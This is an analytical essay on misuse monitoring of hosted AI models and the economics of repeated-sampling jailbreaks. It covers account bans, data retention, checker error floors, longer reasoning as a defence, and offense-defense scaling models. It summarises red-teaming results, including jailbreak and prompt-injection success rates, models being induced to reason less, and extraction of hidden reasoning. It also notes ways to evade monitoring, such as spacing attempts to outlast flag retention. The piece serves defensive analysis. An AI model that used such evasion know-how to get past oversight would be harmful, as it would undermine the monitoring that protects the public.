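Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may then also ban the user's other accounts. But review is slow. A service with ten million requests a day and a 0.1% false-flag rate would produce 10,000 false flags a day. Spending five minutes on each would occupy more than 100 full-time reviewers, which is another reason to combine flags before anyone reads them.

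Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations among its reasons for banning accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. This percentage is not an error rate for monitoring, because most banned users never appealed and the bans include other offences, such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

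Some cases remain hard to judge even after an investigation. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced biology that could also help someone develop weapons, and Anthropic banned the accounts. A professional background neither proves nor rules out a harmful purpose, so approving researchers in advance reduces false alarms, but their work still needs to be monitored.

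Services also have to decide what to tell the user. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This information lets honest users correct a mistake or go elsewhere, but it also helps attackers learn. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a program that saw only whether each request passed reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

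### What a late response cannot undo

Banning a user stops future requests, but the user keeps any answers already given. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into queries from the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a South Korean account of the investigation, adds that some answers were detailed enough for someone with a high-school education to follow. OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not separately notify the authorities. Its policy, as published in April 2026, is to notify police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others.

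Late detection still has some value, because an attacker who needs answers to eight questions may have only two when the company bans the account. The company can also learn from the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company used the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. But an attacker who has already found a reusable jailbreak may need only a new account to continue until the company fixes the weakness.

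### The privacy cost of remembering

Monitoring over time requires records, and many customers don't want a provider to keep any. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it store prompts and answers for at least 30 days, after which it would delete them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. This ruled out "zero data retention", in which a provider stores none of a customer's prompts or answers. Anthropic argued it needed the records to find misuse spread over several requests. Microsoft and other companies restricted their staff's use of the models, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By then, OpenAI had announced a system intended to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' text.

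How much a service has to store depends on the method. The odds calculation needs only the number of requests and flags for each account. The 2025 monitor needs up to 30 prompts per user. These are chosen because they look suspicious, so they may be among the most sensitive things that person has written. Grouping requests across accounts needs some representation of every user's traffic, and a human reviewer needs readable text. Storing only the counts protects privacy best but gives a wrongly accused researcher little evidence to contest a ban.

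Scrambled identifiers hide a person's name from the provider, but they must stay the same for monitoring to work, so they still link everything that person asks through the app. Deleting old records limits how much of this history builds up, but it also helps patient attackers. If a service deletes flags after 30 days, someone who makes one attempt every five weeks never has two on record at once.

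## Who gains when sampling gets cheaper

When a model's answers get cheaper, an attacker can make more attempts for the same money, and a defender can draw and check more candidates. Many people expect the attacker to benefit more. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report on AI and cybersecurity, gives the usual reason: defenders must secure a vast number of entry points, while attackers "need only succeed once". For repeated sampling, the attacker's advantage depends on five premises, and this is only one of them.

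### Five premises behind the attacker's advantage

1. One success is enough. This is true of a single harassing letter, or of an agent that leaks a password once. It is false when the harm takes a long series of correct answers, or when the attacker needs a method that works every time.

2. Attempts are sufficiently independent. This is false when the requests that resisted the first attempts keep resisting, as seems to have happened in Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Dependence can also mislead defenders. After 6,000 attempts at a public prompt-injection challenge had failed, Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

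3. The attacker can recognise a success. This is false for anyone who can't test the answer, and cheaper sampling doesn't make a laboratory test any cheaper. Even specialists disagree about what counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, while Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

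4. Failures are cheap and go unpunished. This is false when flags cost the attacker accounts. In the earlier example of a $50 account that lasts for 100 attempts, nearly all the cost of an attempt is the account, so making requests ten times cheaper hardly helps the attacker.

5. The defender's checker has an error floor, meaning that some harmful answers get through however many samples the defender draws. Only a perfect checker would make this false. *Defense in Depth* assumes the opposite for computer security in general: *Defense in Depth* (2019) gives even the best defences some chance of failure.

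### The defender's exponential advantage, and where it ends

The opposing argument starts with a service that generates n answers to each request and releases the safest. If each answer is independently harmful with probability p and the service's checker is perfect, an attempt succeeds only when all n answers are harmful, which happens with probability p^n. The attacker therefore needs 1/p^n attempts on average instead of 1/p. With p = 10% and n = 3, the service pays three times as much per request, while the attacker's average rises from 10 attempts to 1,000.

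*Defense in Depth* uses the same arithmetic for layers of security. If L is the highest chance of a breach that the defender will accept over N attempts, the number of independent layers it needs is

n = log[1 − (1 − L)^(1/N)] / log p.

When p is 10%, a service that wants to keep the attacker's chance of success at 10% needs three samples per request against 100 attempts, four against 1,000 and five against 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts requires only one more sample per request. On these assumptions, cheaper sampling would favour the defender.

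This advantage ends if the checker has an error floor, meaning that on a share ε of attempts it picks a harmful answer no matter how many candidates it sees. With n ≥ 2 samples, an attempt succeeds with probability of about ε + p^n, so the attacker never needs more than about 1/ε attempts on average. The table uses p = 10% and ε = 0.1%.

| Samples per request | Attempts needed, perfect checker | Attempts needed, with the error floor |
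|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 91 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,000 |

After the fourth sample, more samples bring the service almost no benefit and may even make things worse, as Wachi and colleagues found with one of their reward models. The floor is less useful to attackers if the checker makes all its mistakes on a few requests.

### A tenfold fall in price

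Suppose a service handles one million requests a day. Generating and checking an answer costs 10 cents, and the service charges customers the same amount. An attacker has a jailbreak request, each answer to which has a 1% chance of being harmful, and is willing to spend $10 on it. If the service draws one answer per request, it spends $100,000 a day, and the attacker can make 100 attempts, with a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

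The price then falls to 1 cent, so the same $10 buys 1,000 attempts. The service has a checker with an error floor of 1 in 10,000 and can choose how much of its saving to spend on extra samples. It could also use the extra samples only for suspicious requests. The last row of the table assumes a screen that flags 1% of ordinary requests and 95% of the attacker's, and excludes the screen's cost.

| Samples drawn after the price fall | Daily cost | Attacker's chance of success |
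|---|---|---|
| One for every request | $10,000 | over 99.9% |
| Two for every request | $20,000 | 18% |
| Ten for every request | $100,000 | 10% |
| Ten for flagged requests, one for the rest | $10,900 | 45% |

A service that keeps the whole saving loses badly to the attacker, who can now make ten times as many attempts. If it instead spends a tenth of its old budget on a second sample, it does much better than before the price fell, even against those extra attempts. Eight more samples would cost another $80,000 a day and add little.

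Checking only suspicious requests is much cheaper, but most of the remaining successes come from the 5% of attempts that the screen misses. If the screen caught 99%, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 18%, the same as with two samples for everyone, at about half the cost. Improving the screen can therefore be a better use of money than buying more samples.

The defender's gain doesn't last. If the price falls tenfold again, $10 buys the attacker 10,000 attempts. The service can now afford 100 samples per request, but the error floor is still 1 in 10,000, so the attacker's chance is back to 63%. A third tenfold fall raises it above 99.9%. Once extra samples stop helping, the service has to cut its error floor tenfold for every tenfold fall in price to keep the attacker's chance the same.

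These figures are based on the assumption that the service pays for the extra samples. If it charged customers for all ten after the first price fall, a request would cost 10 cents again, and the attacker would have only 100 attempts and a 1% chance. But ordinary customers would get no benefit from cheaper computing, and a competitor could undercut the service.

Some drawbacks of defense don't shrink as computing gets cheaper. For example, a wrongly refused request is as bad for the customer as before. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the models' system card, notes that Anthropic widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers and was still working to reduce false positives.

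Attempts also vary in how much computing they need. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attacks by computing used instead of the number of queries. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, an attack that optimised its text mathematically needed about 400 trillion operations per request to succeed on half of the requests. An attack that applied ready-made templates needed 23 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model took 20 times as much computing to break as the 0.5-billion-parameter version under the first attack, but only 2.8 times as much under the second. An attacker will normally choose the method that needs less computing, so a defender who tests only the more demanding one will overestimate how much protection a larger model gives.

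### Longer reasoning instead of more samples

More samples cannot lower the error floor, but better judgement might. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a service can spend compute on longer reasoning instead of more answers. Longer reasoning is meant to lower p and needs no separate checker, whereas drawing more samples does not change p and relies on a checker to choose among the results.

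In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how long the model reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, without training the models against the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker wrote to push it towards a particular wrong answer.

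The attacker could fill the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour, or let another model try up to 25 times and learn from each failure. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the target model reasoned longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions in a web page. A few attacks became more successful at first as reasoning increased, apparently because the target model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

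An unrealistically strong attacker, who could directly optimise the model's internal representation of the text, was harder to stop. Longer reasoning helped in nearly all of these tests, but an attacker with enough control still succeeded almost every time.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning gave better protection against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, even when the score counted only the worst tenth of the answers to each request. But when an attacking model could rephrase the request, it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the rephrased request often had no obvious harmful purpose and answering it may not have broken any rule.

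They found other exceptions:

- Altered images still fooled a vision model fairly often at the longest reasoning setting.
- Attackers could sometimes persuade a model to reason less, which made it easier to break. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- At a given setting, attacks succeeded more often in the cases where the model had reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

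The human tests are the most useful for judging the effect of a fall in price. Forty testers attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. These averages are rough because there were only 20 successes at each level. Going from the least reasoning to the most only about doubled the number of attempts, far less than the hundredfold increase that three ideal samples would give. An attacker whose attempts became ten times cheaper would still pay much less per success.

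### Which models benefit from more computing

The exceptions may occur because reasoning can only help a model that still understands its input under attack. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (October 2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues proposed that extra computing helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If so, models already trained to resist attacks would benefit most.

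McDonald and colleagues tested three related vision models with little, moderate and extensive training against altered images. The attacker adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers increased the model's computation by repeating, up to five times, an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. Under the larger of two image changes, this raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 on the least resistant model, from 6.7 to 9.2 on the middle one and from 25.4 to 63.2 on the most resistant.

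A second test, in which the models reasoned about images altered in advance, gives weaker support. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for the least resistant model and by 11 for the most resistant. McDonald and colleagues count only the larger gain as statistically significant, but this does not show that the two gains differ, and the test used only 200 images. A newer reasoning model gained significantly from longer reasoning only after the researchers had trained its image-processing part to resist attacks.

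The hypothesis is plausible for images, but these experiments did not test harmful text requests, and most of the models were small. If it holds more generally, cheaper computing will widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended services. Since attackers can choose the weaker services, extra protection at the strongest ones may do little to reduce overall risk.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning raised QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection from about 35% to 75%, but it made almost no difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

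Longer reasoning did harm when the attacker could read it. When harmful content anywhere in the reasoning counted as a failure, resistance on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the limit on reasoning length rose. Wu and colleagues explain this with the formula for repeated attempts, treating each extra token as another chance to reveal something harmful. Many companies hide the reasoning, but participants in a public competition extracted it from each of two OpenAI models at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

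Other studies differ on whether more reasoning makes models safer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that one open model refused less reliably when a prompt made it reason for longer than usual. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that high reasoning effort reduced one attack's success to zero on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, while most models remained vulnerable at low effort.

In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and none with medium reasoning. Reasoning may not explain the zero, because the service rejected most of those requests with an error before the model produced any output. By contrast, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent with safeguards on, attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting and on none when it did not, according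 to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

These results support longer reasoning where the rule is clear and the model can identify which text to ignore. The evidence is much weaker for harmful requests, the main target of best-of-N attacks. Wu and colleagues noted that nobody had properly explored how drawing many answers in parallel affects security. The selection experiments described earlier have since tested this, but have not compared it with longer reasoning that uses the same amount of computing. For attackers, *Jailbreak-Zero* made a direct comparison and found that, for a given amount of computing, generating many attempts in parallel usually beat refining a few, provided the attacking model was strong.

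### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their model of software security, an attacker and a defender search independently for the V flaws in a program, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker ends up with an average of

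x(V − x)/V

usable ones. With ten flaws in total, that is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five and none when each finds all ten. More investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a larger army eventually leaves no gaps in the line.

This pattern arises whenever four conditions hold. First, a defender who makes the maximum effort at any one point can stop nearly every attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can make that effort at every point. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds at least partly if it succeeds at any one.

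Repeated sampling meets some of these conditions. Every request passes through the hosted service, so the defender, unlike an army, doesn't have to guess where the attack will come. But if the defense has an error floor, each attempt has a small chance of success even when the defender makes the maximum effort, and an attacker who makes enough attempts will probably succeed. In the worked example, the first price fall can therefore help the defender and later ones help the attacker, which is the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern.

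Their analysis of missile defence is a closer fit. If a defender fires D interceptors at A missiles, and each interceptor hits with probability P, the expected number of missiles that strike the target is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where Q is the chance that a missile which gets past the interceptors hits. Doubling both sides' missiles leaves the number of interceptors per missile unchanged, so twice as many get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that more investment on both sides probably always favours the attacker here.

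A service starts in a better position than the ship. Most of its cost comes from ordinary customers, whose traffic doesn't grow with the attacker's budget, so when the price of sampling falls, it can draw more samples per request. This advantage disappears at the error floor, where the expected number of successful attacks grows in proportion to the number of attempts, as it does with missiles.

The software model fits better when both sides are searching for reusable jailbreaks. The defender can pay for this search once, before release, instead of on every request. In the worked example, one day's saving of $90,000 would buy nine million attempts against the service's own safeguards at the new price. Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that the defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which is likely if they use similar automated tools.

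This favours the defender in the end only if the number of important weaknesses is limited and fixes come faster than new models introduce new weaknesses. Neither condition is certain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even ordinary software has more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit.

### Monitored services, unmonitored services and downloadable weights

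*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defining a single balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity is probably neither feasible nor desirable. The same applies to repeated sampling, because the five premises hold to very different degrees in different settings.

On a well-monitored hosted service, the defender probably gains from cheaper sampling. Flags and lost accounts limit attackers more than the price of sampling does, and cheaper sampling hardly reduces either. It also lets the service review a user's whole history or look for links between accounts for less money. The defender loses this advantage if attackers can get new accounts cheaply and the service can't link them, or if someone finds a jailbreak that works with few attempts and raises few flags.

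Cheaper attacks also make a fast response more valuable. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who divides spending between finding weaknesses and responding to attacks, knowing that the attacker will adapt. When attacks were cheapest, the best plan put all additional spending into response. In the model's units, this plan led to an expected time under compromise of 0.30 and a total cost of 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who could invest only in finding weaknesses. This result supports quick bans and quick fixes for reusable jailbreaks.

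On an unmonitored hosted service, the attacker gains in the long run. The service may benefit from the first price fall if it spends some of the saving on extra samples or a better screen, but after that it must reduce the checker's errors as fast as prices fall to keep up. Safeguards are improving. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5. But a tenfold price fall could outweigh that improvement, because it would let an attacker make 150 attempts for the former price of 15 and, if attempts were independent, succeed against Opus 5 about 18% of the time.

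Attackers gain when a model's weights can be downloaded, because none of a hosted service's defences apply. They often don't need to retry, so cheaper computing matters mainly because it affects who can run the most capable models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that better models may not always protect against misuse of weaker ones. For example, a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker one.

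Open weights can also make hosted services easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attack texts on one open model and tried them on another, which stood in for a closed service. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests within ten queries. This rate is modest, but the computationally intensive part of the search ran on the attacker's own computer, where no service could limit or flag it.
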